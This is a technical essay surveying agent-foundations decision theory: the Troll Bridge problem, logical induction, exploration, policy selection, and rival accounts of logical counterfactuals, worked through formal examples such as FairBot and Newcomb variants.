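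## Agents that condition with probabilities instead of proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example showed that an agent's conditional expectations can be untrustworthy even if it gives every action a probability above zero. In an illustrative case, the agent's usual action is worth 5 and its best action is worth 10, but it takes the best action if and only if cosmic rays damage its hardware. The damage has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and would cause later mistakes that lower the value by 20. The probability that the agent takes the best action is then one in a million, and so is the probability that it takes the best action *and* has damaged hardware. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1, so conditional on taking the best action, the agent is certain its hardware is damaged. It therefore values that action at 10 − 20 = −10 and keeps to its usual one.

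Making the damage rarer, even one in a billion, doesn't change the result, because both probabilities shrink together and their ratio is still 1. An agent that conditions on a rare action evaluates the circumstances that would most often cause that action, and here only damage would cause it.

The error shrinks if the agent sometimes takes the action for reasons other than hardware damage. Suppose it also takes the best action at random once in 200 decisions, whatever the state of its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, the chance of damage is now about 0.02%. The agent therefore values the action at about 9.996 and starts choosing it. Random exploration helps a learning agent in the same way. Randomizing works here because the payoff does not depend on whether the agent acted at random.

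### A bridge for an agent that can take risks

The proof-based agent's refusal to cross the troll's bridge could be excused because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot weigh a small danger against a large gain. *Troll Bridge* removes this limitation by giving the problem to an agent that maximises expected utility. There was some reason to hope that probabilities would help. When an agent has to trust its own later decisions, Löb's theorem obstructs agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, but Stuart Armstrong noted that it does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for such agents.

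In the probabilistic Troll Bridge, the agent's probability distribution P respects logic. It gives probability 0 to every statement that the agent's logic refutes, and so probability 1 to every statement that the logic proves. The agent goes through these rules in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(not cross) = 0, do not cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and do not cross if they tie.

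Rules 1 and 2 are a chicken rule for probabilities, and they cover the cases in which a conditional expectation would be undefined. If the agent crosses because of rule 1, the troll blows up the bridge. The payoffs are still 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying off the bridge.

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent's own logic can carry out this argument:

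1. Suppose that the logic proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must have done so by rule 1 or rule 3.
3. The agent reaches rule 3 only if crossing has a positive probability. It is certain of X, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off. Rule 3 would then keep it off the bridge.
4. So the agent crosses by rule 1, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. Therefore, if the logic proves X, X is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves X.

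The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it does not cross. But if rule 3 had led it to cross, it would have received 10.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss is. Suppose an explosion has a utility of −0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it considered an explosion more than 99.99999% likely. But the same proof, with the new payoff in X, gives crossing an expected utility of −0.000001, which is still less than 0, so this agent refuses.

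It also doesn't matter how much the agent trusts its own logic. Even if it thinks rule 1 has only a one-in-a-billion chance of applying, that chance makes up its entire probability of crossing once it believes X. Conditional on crossing, it is therefore certain that rule 1 has applied. The arithmetic is the same as in the cosmic-ray example, but there the agent really would take the best action only if something went wrong. On the bridge, the agent's code would let it cross for a good reason, and only its belief in X prevents this.

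Demski regards this reasoning as plainly circular, since this agent lacks the proof-based agent's excuse. Even if the agent suspected that crossing was foolish, it would not be justified in being certain of it.

Changing the agent's code does not help much. If the agent crosses when the expected utilities tie, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge then too, but the original troll is enough. An agent that is certain of X expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, so no tie arises in the proof. Swapping rules 1 and 2 does not help either. A similar swap let the proof-based agent cross, but that troll tested PA's consistency, whereas this one responds to the rule that made the agent cross.

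### Proofs that the agent has not found

No real agent gives probability 0 to everything its logic refutes, although ordinary probability theory requires it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

One reader of *Troll Bridge* therefore suggested that an agent without such omniscience could estimate a 99% chance of crossing safely, and so cross. Demski replied that the argument requires only that the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Finding it would remove the agent's uncertainty about crossing.

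Another reader asked whether the proof would exist for such an agent. Step 3 assumes that if X has a proof, the agent believes X. If that means any proof in PA, the agent may not have found it and might still cross for a good reason. If it means a proof that the agent's search will find, the step works. But a limited search finds only finitely many theorems, and the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Demski chose the second reading and pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. He granted that this requires extra assumptions, because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof about itself. His reply is plausible, but the exchange did not include a worked-out proof.

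Logical induction is a more careful way to model uncertainty about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day a slow deductive process adds more theorems, and the prices adjust. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits from it. This condition implies many good properties. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the prices eventually give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7, long before anyone computes them. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that these properties hold only in the long run, that their algorithm is impractical, and that it does not make decisions.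 To turn it into an agent, one adds a rule such as "take the action with the highest expected utility at today's prices".

### Exploration and the chicken rule

If the agent simply crossed from time to time, one would expect it to find out that the bridge is safe. *Troll Bridge* argues against this remedy by connecting random exploration to the chicken rule through a series of small changes:

- If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
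- If an action has probability 0, take it.
- If an action has a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

A rule about proofs and a rule about zero probabilities are equivalent if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the statements it can refute. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε extends the rule to rare actions, which the agent has little experience of and may misjudge. Random exploration then replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of chance. This ensures that each action occurs in the agent's experience, whereas the chicken rule ensures only that each action occurs in some model of the agent's logic.

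Demski argues that the troll should also punish exploration, since it punishes crossing "for a dumb reason". In his version for a learning agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The Löbian argument then works much as before. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 in a given round, it crosses only if it is exploring or its logic is inconsistent, and it gets −10 either way.

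Experience does not correct this belief, because whether the agent habitually crosses or stays off, its habit produces evidence that supports that habit. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and then flips a fair coin to decide whether to cross. If it crosses in the other rounds, crossing yields about 9.9 on average. If it stays off in the other rounds, it crosses only while exploring, so crossing always yields −10.

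A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can therefore keep crossing indefinitely if it initially values crossing highly enough. Demski does not consider such learners real victims of Troll Bridge, even though some never learn to cross, because he is concerned with agents that end up refusing to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

He claims that this happens to an exploring agent based on logical induction. Facing a long series of bridges, the agent may cross for a long time, get 10 in nearly every round and apparently learn that crossing is safe, but it eventually finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. He omits the proof of his claim, saying only that this case is more complicated than the earlier ones.

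### When the predictor has less time to think

Exploration also fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. It fails there because the predictor cannot respond to exploration, unlike the troll, which defeats exploration by responding to it. The payoffs are the usual $1,000 and a possible $1,000,000.

In the version for proof-based agents, the predictor searches for a proof in PA+1 that the agent will take one box. The agent reasons in PA but has much more time, so it can run the predictor's entire search and find out what is in the boxes. Taking both then gets it $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor therefore finds no proof that the agent takes one box, and the agent gets only $1,000.

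*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017) adapts the problem to logical induction. The agent uses the market's prices on day n, but the predictor has time to compute them only up to an earlier day, g(n). The predictor fills the box if its prices give at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box. Suppose again that the agent explores in 1% of rounds by flipping a coin, and that the predictor knows the agent's usual choice but cannot foresee the exploration. The payoffs below were calculated by hand.

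| Agent's usual choice | Predicted chance of taking one box | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 99.5% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | 0.5% | $0 | $1,000 |

Whether the agent usually takes one box or both, it finds that taking both pays $1,000 more, so it ends up habitually taking both and earning $1,000. When it explores by taking one box, the box is empty, because the predictor had no sign that this round would be different. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* gives this as the reason exploration fails here. *Predictable Exploration* says that exploration tells the agent what happens if it takes an action "unpredictably, rather than predictably", but only a predictable choice of one box earns the million.

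The agent's estimates are correct for the rounds in which it explores, and a causal decision theorist would accept them, since the predictor has already decided whether to fill the box. But the estimates hold the prediction fixed, so they cannot show what the agent would earn with a different habit. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related limit for reinforcement learners that choose by estimating the value of each action. Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal for an agent following it. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would gain $1,000 by taking both.

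### Exploring early

One remedy is to explore in a way that the predictor can foresee. But if the agent can foresee it too, it knows which action it will take, and its expectations conditional on the other actions become unreliable again. *Predictable Exploration* avoids this by using an earlier state of the market, such as the one on day log n, to make the decision. The exploration looks random at that day's prices, but anyone who runs the market for longer can predict it. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor would then fill the box in rounds when the agent was going to explore by taking one box, so the agent would learn that taking one box pays $1,000,000.

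The drawback is that the agent makes its decisions with less knowledge. Being predictable can also leave it open to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, so the agent would learn to defect as well. The post therefore suggests exploring over policies instead of single actions. One such policy is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. This gives an opponent who can foresee the policy a reason to cooperate. But according to the post, simple agents based on logical induction would still defect against NicerBot. A shrewd opponent could also cooperate selectively to train the agent to adopt a more generous policy.

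Early exploration leaves a problem for later stages of the market, which can predict whether the agent will explore. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* studies this problem in a small formal model. The agent starts with an accurate prior and receives an observation from which it can infer whether it will explore. It then states what it expects from each action. The agent is scored on its payoff and on the accuracy of its forecast for the action it takes. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on every action, because it might explore, but it loses any other information in the observation. An agent that uses the observation may learn that it will not explore, and then some actions have probability zero.

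A commenter on that post called exploration a hack, arguing that an agent that has not finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that a good decision theory should make do with that uncertainty. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all algorithms for choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds rely on exploration. The reply was that exploring in the early rounds of such problems provides information for later ones, whereas in a single decision it only makes the conditionals well-defined. The post's author agreed that exploration was a hack but was willing to rely on it while studying counterfactuals.

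### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Policy selection combines an early decision with later knowledge. The agent runs the market to an early day, f(n), and uses those prices to choose a policy, a program that turns the prices of day n into an action. It then runs the market to day n and applies the program. In the early stage, the agent occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to.

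This solves Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n) that the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose. When the agent chooses, it does not know what is in the box, but it can see that a policy of taking one box goes with a full box. With the 95% threshold, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that the agent needs to take one box only slightly more than 95% of the time. Taking both boxes in the remaining rounds raises its average to nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box.

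A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why a proof-based agent cannot easily do the same. The agent would have to stop its search early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's stronger logic has not led to a false prediction. According to the comment, Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that any stopping point meets both conditions. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger logic within limits, so it probably has a suitable time to decide.

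An agent using the same method takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem and refuses the blackmailer whose message reaches payers only when there is no disaster. But the method's success depends on f. For example, a predictor might ask the agent for money if a certain digit of π is even, and give it a larger sum if the digit is odd, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case. Before knowing the digit, the agent does better by adopting a policy of paying. If the early market can already compute the digit, this reason to pay disappears. A slower-growing f preserves the reason to pay in more such cases, but the agent also takes longer to reach sensible policies, because the early market's probabilities are less accurate about everything else too.

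Demski gives a case where even a very early decision may come too late. A creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it chooses to plant. But a designer might reasonably give it axioms about itself or sensory input, and it could then infer its existence before choosing any policy.

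He calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no principle for choosing f. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested having a still earlier market decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra layers may help in particular cases but do not resolve the basic conflict. The market must run long enough to learn what the agent needs, but not so long that it learns things the agent would do better to ignore. No general method can separate useful from harmful knowledge in advance.

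The method also implies a different view of counterfactuals. The agent conditions on its policy while it is still uncertain, instead of looking for a special rule about what would happen if it acted differently. Conditioning at different times gives different answers, and Demski thinks that none is uniquely correct, though some come close to what people usually mean by a counterfactual.

### Whether policy selection gets across

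Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails on Troll Bridge. In his version, staying off pays 5, crossing because of the chosen policy pays 10, and crossing while exploring pays 0. His sketch of the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that by day f(n) there is a proof that crossing in round n pays 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in round n. Either it is exploring, or its chosen policy made it cross.
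3. For large n, the early market's prices respect the proof closely enough for the agent to choose a policy that stays off. So it must be exploring, and crossing pays 0.
4. So for large n, if there is such a proof by day f(n), its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing pays 0 when n is large.

A slower-growing f does not avoid the problem, because the proof eventually becomes available to the early market as long as f keeps growing. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail.

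A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed that an agent could decide to stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop while its beliefs were still too poor to judge anything well. The reader also suggested letting the agent return to an earlier state of belief after finding a harmful argument. Demski answered with the example of a predictor that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers this scheme. An agent that discovers the scheme and then forgets it no longer knows how to get the reward, and the predictor still punishes it.

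Paul Christiano doubted the Löbian argument. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would immediately wipe out that trader. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a post from February 2018, followed up this exchange by considering an agent that chooses actions directly, with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying off. The disputed step is again whether the agent must act on a proof once it exists.

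The post introduces an "enforcer", a trader that buys shares in successful crossings whenever their price falls below 51 cents. As long as it has enough money, it keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.5, and the agent crosses. In a standard logical inductor, however, a trader that buys shares in a proven statement cannot lose, so its budget does not limit how many it buys. Once a proof against crossing appeared, even a small trader could buy enough shares to overwhelm the enforcer. The proof would therefore stop the agent from crossing, as the Löbian argument requires. The post concludes that a standard inductor can apparently end up refusing to cross, and that one whose prices jump to 100% when a statement is proved probably does.

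It then changes the budget rule to limit how many shares a trader can buy at once. A proof against crossing is no longer guaranteed to overpower the enforcer, so step 3 fails and the Löbian argument cannot produce the proof. Traders who bet against crossing lose money on average because most crossings succeed. If the enforcer starts with enough money and news of explosions does not reach the market disproportionately early, the agent keeps crossing except when exploration makes it do otherwise. This conclusion also relies on an unproved but plausible claim that a gambler with losing odds is very unlikely ever to catch up with a much richer opponent.

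Some trading strategies can exploit the modified market, so it is not strictly a logical inductor. According to the post, however, it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The result therefore weakens the claim that every agent of this general kind must eventually refuse to cross. It is not a general remedy, because the designer has to build in a wealthy trader that already favours crossing. According to the post, the construction is "horribly hacky" and a real solution will probably not use exploration.

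## Proposed replacements for conditioning, tried on the cases

An agent that conditions on its own move treats the move as evidence and infers whatever would have led to it. A replacement for conditioning has to specify which facts change with the supposed move and which stay fixed. In Troll Bridge, PA's consistency should stay fixed, so that crossing brings 10 and wading brings 0. But in the match with FairBot, what PA proves about the agent's move should change with the move, so that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1. Both are facts about what PA proves, so a rule that treats all such facts alike gets one of the cases wrong. Applications to these cases without a named source are derived by hand from the proposed rules, and are not results from the literature.

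### Whether an impossible premise has consequences

On the standard account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when, among the possible worlds where A is true, C is true in those most similar to ours. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is trivially true whatever C is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts this result. He argues that some of these conditionals sound false because people who accept "if A, then C" reject "if A, then not C" as a rule of thumb, which works only when A is possible.

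On this view, "if the program crossed, it would get 10" and "if the program crossed, it would get −10" are both true of a program that wades, so neither helps it choose. This does not rule out every replacement for conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the hypotheticals an agent compares as tools, like "notes on scratch paper", rather than as beliefs or possible worlds. A tool can be useful without being true, but preferring some notes to others still requires a standard.

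Defenders of impossible worlds reject Williamson's conclusion. They add worlds in which impossible things happen and apply the similarity test to those too, so that a conditional with an impossible premise can be false. Whether it is false then depends on which impossible worlds count as most similar to the actual one. PA proves that Demski's proof-based agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. A world in which the agent crosses and the bridge blows up therefore fits every theorem of PA, while a world in which it crosses safely violates that one. If similarity means fitting PA's theorems, crossing again brings −10. It brings 10 only if PA's consistency counts for more than that theorem.

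The similarity account also doesn't determine what defecting against FairBot would bring until someone supplies the similarity ordering. Suppose that a program cooperates with FairBot and PA proves it. In the most similar world where the program defects, FairBot may still have its proof, in which case defecting brings 3. Or the proof may disappear along with the cooperation, in which case defecting brings 1.

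Schwarz also worried that supposing the impossible could violate the laws of probability. An agent that supposes "A and not A" seems to give probability 1 to both A and its negation, which should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this confuses the agent's use of "not" with the theorist's. The agent may be reasoning with a deviant "not", while the theorist describes its beliefs using the ordinary one, and the probabilities in the theorist's description still add up. He suggests understanding impossible suppositions in general as shifts in what the agent's words mean. To evaluate a conditional, one looks for reinterpretations that make the premise true and checks whether the conclusion holds under them. He grants that context affects which reinterpretations are reasonable, so the problem "lingers". For the bridge, one would need to know whether a reasonable reinterpretation of "the program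 crosses" also changes what "PA is consistent" means.

### Cutting links between logical facts

Functional decision theory specifies what changes by means of a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operation that would revise an agent's probabilities on the supposition of any logical sentence. With it, one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They did not know how to define this operation, so they assumed that the agent receives a graph along with its probabilities. The graph has nodes for physical facts and for the outputs of mathematical functions, including F, the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

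E[V | do(F = a)],

where V is the payoff. The expression do(F = a) is causal decision theory's arrow-cutting intervention, applied to F instead of to the agent's physical move.

The arrows out of F represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common history. If both happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, and choosing a green one instead would not change the colour of the other.

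In the version of the case that Soares and Fallenstein draw, the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The graph needs arrows from F to both players' moves and from both moves to the payoff. It also needs a separate random variable, with an arrow to the opponent's move, that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses. Setting F to "cooperate" gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

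Without the arrow from F to the opponent's move, the agent would defect, as causal decision theory does. It should also defect if the connection is less than 75% accurate. The decision therefore depends on information the agent is given in advance. To build the graph on its own, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the opponent's code, even if the programmer had used another language or deliberately disguised it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

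On Troll Bridge, the natural graph has an arrow from PA's consistency to the state of the bridge and none from F to PA's consistency. An agent that is 99% sure of PA's consistency then expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 from crossing, so it crosses. If inconsistency would have made the agent cross, the graph also has an arrow from consistency to F, but the intervention cuts it, a step that Eisenstat found missing from logical implication.

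Against FairBot, the graph needs an arrow from F to "PA proves that the agent cooperates". With that arrow, the agent calculates that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, so it cooperates. If the agent is an ordinary program that halts, a proof in PA can trace its computation, so FairBot finds that proof and the agent actually gets 2. Without the arrow, the agent defects and gets 1.

So graph surgery handles both cases if F has an arrow to one fact about provability and none to the other. The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't clearly tell us to draw the graph that way. FairBot only searches for proofs about the agent's function, and doesn't run it or contain a model of it. The reliable match between FairBot's move and the agent's might be a reason to include the arrow, but a graph built from provable implications would also have an arrow from crossing to inconsistency,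 since PA proves that implication for the proof-based agent.

Experience with the chosen action may not reveal a wrong arrow in the agent's causal graph. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states a condition that ordinary interventions satisfy: setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway must leave everything else unchanged. The paper calls this "consistency", which is unrelated to the consistency of PA. The condition constrains what the graph implies about the action the agent takes, but not about the others. An agent that wades because its graph links crossing to disaster satisfies the condition every time.

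*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) approaches Newcomb's problem through a series of simpler ones, starting with the smoking lesion. It suggests focusing on a variant in which the lesion affects the person's decision rule and not just the desire to smoke. That variant is the closest to Troll Bridge, where an inconsistency would make the agent cross by affecting its search for proofs. If the graph has an arrow from the lesion to the decision and none back, surgery recommends smoking for the same reason it recommends crossing.

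### Kocurek's assumption

Kocurek avoids an impossible premise by having the agent suppose that "my algorithm, whichever it is" returns a given action, rather than that f, the function the agent actually uses, returns it. The two suppositions are equivalent only under an assumption he calls Counterfactual Robustness, which requires the agent to remain certain under each supposition that f is its algorithm.

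People rarely meet this condition, since they don't know exactly how they make decisions. Kocurek mentions possible exceptions, such as someone who has learned their algorithm from brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that they are certain they would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

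The agents in Troll Bridge and in the match with FairBot are of this kind, because the Löbian arguments rely on what their code does. But an agent can know its code without satisfying Kocurek's assumption, which requires the agent to stay certain of its code under the supposition. An agent that knows it runs f might reason that if it crossed, it would have to be running different code. Kocurek notes that his assumption conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Under Nolan's principle, supposing that "my algorithm" crosses leads to a world where the agent runs a different algorithm.

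Without the assumption, Troll Bridge becomes easier. The agent considers other programs that cross, and PA remains consistent whichever program is at the bridge. FairBot is harder, because programs that make the same move can get different payoffs. A program that always cooperates gets 2. A program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent also cooperates, but PA cannot prove that it does, so FairBot defects and the program gets 0. A counterfactual about the agent's move therefore has to specify which program the agent would have been.

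Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a theory in which the agent asks, "What if I used a different function?" In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. To make the prediction match the new action, the agent has to imagine that its actual function behaved like the substitute, which is again an impossible premise. Kocurek's reading avoids this if the predictor would have modelled whichever algorithm the agent had, but not if it would have modelled f regardless.

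### Denying the counterfactual or changing the code

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. The first, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know which action it will take and can ask what follows from each option. Once it knows its action, the implications about the other options are vacuously true and no longer useful.

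Taylor regarded the proof-based agent as essentially an example of nonrealism, so that agent's results apply here too. It wades at Troll Bridge and does not get 2 from FairBot. She accepted that nonrealism probably needs a chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents with one. Nonrealism also weakens the criticism of the agent that wades, because if there is no fact about what crossing would have brought, the agent's belief about it cannot be false. One can still say that programs that cross get 10, but Taylor found it a drawback that agents with different knowledge have no common basis for judging one another's choices.

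Taylor's second proposal, which she preferred, lets an agent's source code depend on its policy. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A and then does X. Under this proposal, if it had done Y, it would have had different code, say B, and would have read B instead of A. This world is consistent, but it differs from the actual one in the past as well, since the programmers must have written B. A proof that A takes the five then doesn't establish what B would get for taking the ten, so Taylor considers the chicken rule unnecessary. An agent that reasons this way can know its code and still violate Kocurek's assumption.

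Taylor did not specify how to choose B. A commenter suggested making it identical to A except for its output in the current situation, and she accepted this as one version of her idea. In a single game, B then behaves like a program that always makes the supposed move. Suppose the agent runs a best-first search over what PA proves about these programs, and checks crossing before wading. On Troll Bridge, the program that always crosses gets −10 at level 0 and 10 at every higher level, so PA proves neither payoff. The agent still wades, because wading provably brings 0, but it no longer believes that crossing would be a disaster. If it searches in PA+1, it crosses.

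The next table applies the same method to FairBot, with an agent that checks cooperation before it checks defection. The program that always cooperates gets 2 at every level.

| Level | Payoff of the program that always defects | Agent searching in PA | FairBot's move | Agent searching in PA+1 | FairBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
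| 1 | 1 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 and above | 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

The agent that searches in PA correctly works out that a program that always cooperates gets 2. It cooperates for that reason but gets 0, because PA doesn't prove that the agent itself cooperates. The exception at level 1 comes from the claim that always defecting gets 3, which is true at level 0. An agent that uses PA+1 ignores that level, cooperates at every level and gets 2. Stronger axioms could not produce this result for the ordinary proof-based agent, whose conditionals are about its own move. The result also depends on which action the agent checks first. If it checks defecting first, it defects at level 0, so FairBot defects from level 1 on and the agent again gets 0.

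Taylor acknowledged that inserting a special case has another weakness, since a troll could treat the special case as a dumb reason for crossing and blow up the bridge. The agent would then need to imagine a program that crosses for a good reason, and the proposal includes no method for finding one.

Demski objected that consistent worlds with different code might differ from the real one in irrelevant ways. Suppose an agent has repeatedly received 10 for going left. To evaluate going right, it imagines having code that goes right despite that experience. Such code might be most likely in a world where going right usually yields 100, and the agent would then go right for no good reason. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises utility and goes right anyway. She expected her proposal to resemble evidential decision theory, since both treat the sort of agent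 one is as a consequence of one's policy. Demski later found the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail in this way.

### Counterfactuals as limited knowledge

Another approach treats counterfactuals as part of an agent's incomplete picture of the world. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* illustrates this with two players who each choose A or B. Both get 10 if both choose A, and otherwise both get nothing. The first player will choose A. The second learns either this or that both players will make the same choice. In each case the second player chooses A, so both statements are true and the physical situation is the same. But the first player's choice seems fixed if the second knows only that it will be A, and seems to vary with the second's own choice if they know only that the choices will match. If they know both facts, choosing A is the only consistent option,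 so they have no alternative to compare it with.

A later post, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, turns this into a procedure. If only one action is consistent with what the agent knows, the agent erases some of that knowledge until several consistent possibilities remain, then chooses the best. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. It then needs no chicken rule or random exploration to see that a smaller p is better. The post describes playing chicken as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten.

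On Troll Bridge, an agent that forgets its code no longer has a reason to see crossing as a sign that PA is inconsistent, so it crosses if it is fairly confident that PA is consistent. But if the troll responds to the rule that made the agent cross, as in the version for agents that use probabilities, the agent has forgotten the information it needs. The procedure gives no answer until someone specifies how much of the code the agent forgets.

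Forgetting too much is also a problem against FairBot, since some programs that cooperate get 2 and others get 0. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* discusses a similar case, in which taking one box leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it can't work out what either first choice is worth. The post's solution is to compare plans that cover all the choices. This works for future choices, but a plan to cooperate does not determine whether PA can prove that the agent cooperates. The agent would have to remember that its move is provable, and whether it is provable depends on the code the agent has erased.

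One commenter on the Cooperation Game post proposed that an agent could avoid reasoning about actions it doesn't take by trying to prove that it wins *if PA proves that it takes a certain action*. Suppose an agent playing against FairBot cooperates if PA proves the sentence "if PA proves that I cooperate, I get at least 2", and otherwise defects. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, FairBot cooperates, so the agent gets at least 2 whichever move it makes. PA therefore proves the sentence, the agent cooperates, and FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates too.

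If the agent's goal is exactly 2, the corresponding sentence is true only because the agent's search for it succeeds, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate in the same self-fulfilling way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* strengthens this result by removing Critch's assumption that checking a proof inside the theory takes a proof only proportionally longer than the original. It proves a weaker, polynomial limit on the length and shows that this is enough.

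On the bridge, the corresponding agent crosses if PA proves "if PA proves that I cross, I get 10". PA does not prove this, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so the agent wades without concluding that crossing is bad. If the agent searches for a proof in PA+1 instead, it crosses. The proposal therefore handles both cases well, but it needs a fixed standard of winning. The commenter acknowledged that getting from such a standard back to maximising utility was harder.

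### Demski's counterfactuals

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski tries to reconcile his defence of conditional probabilities with his worry about Troll Bridge. He proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations in the real world, but that the agent should not use the conditional expectations to compute the counterfactual ones. The two may then differ in the hypothetical situations the agent considers.

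He begins with a permissive theory that constrains counterfactual beliefs almost as little as the axioms of probability constrain ordinary ones. Its main requirement is that if B is true and "A would be true if B were" holds, then A is true. This is close to the causal modellers' condition, since it also constrains only what actually happens. The agent takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation and has no chicken rule.

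For Troll Bridge, Demski describes an agent that expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, both counterfactually and conditionally. Suppose its logic proves that crossing brings −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so the agent still crosses. It does so for a good reason, so the bridge holds. The Löbian argument works only if an agent with this proof would stay off the bridge unless something had gone wrong. Since this agent would cross anyway, the argument never produces the proof, and in reality both expectations stay at 10.

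Demski thinks the permissive theory allows too much. He claims that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. Such an agent can also fail to learn. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and a possible $10 in the large one, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the large box. On the physical hypothesis, taking one box brings 10p dollars and taking both brings 1 + 10p. On the logical hypothesis, taking one box brings $10 and taking both brings $1. An agent that believes the physical hypothesis may take one box, receive $10, and conclude that taking both would have brought $11, and its later observations need not correct this belief.

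The same can happen in repeated matches with FairBot. Under the physical hypothesis, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 1 + 2p for defecting, where p is the probability that FairBot cooperates. An agent that keeps this hypothesis defects in every match and gets 1 each time. The permissive theory therefore allows this mistake as well as the right choice on the bridge.

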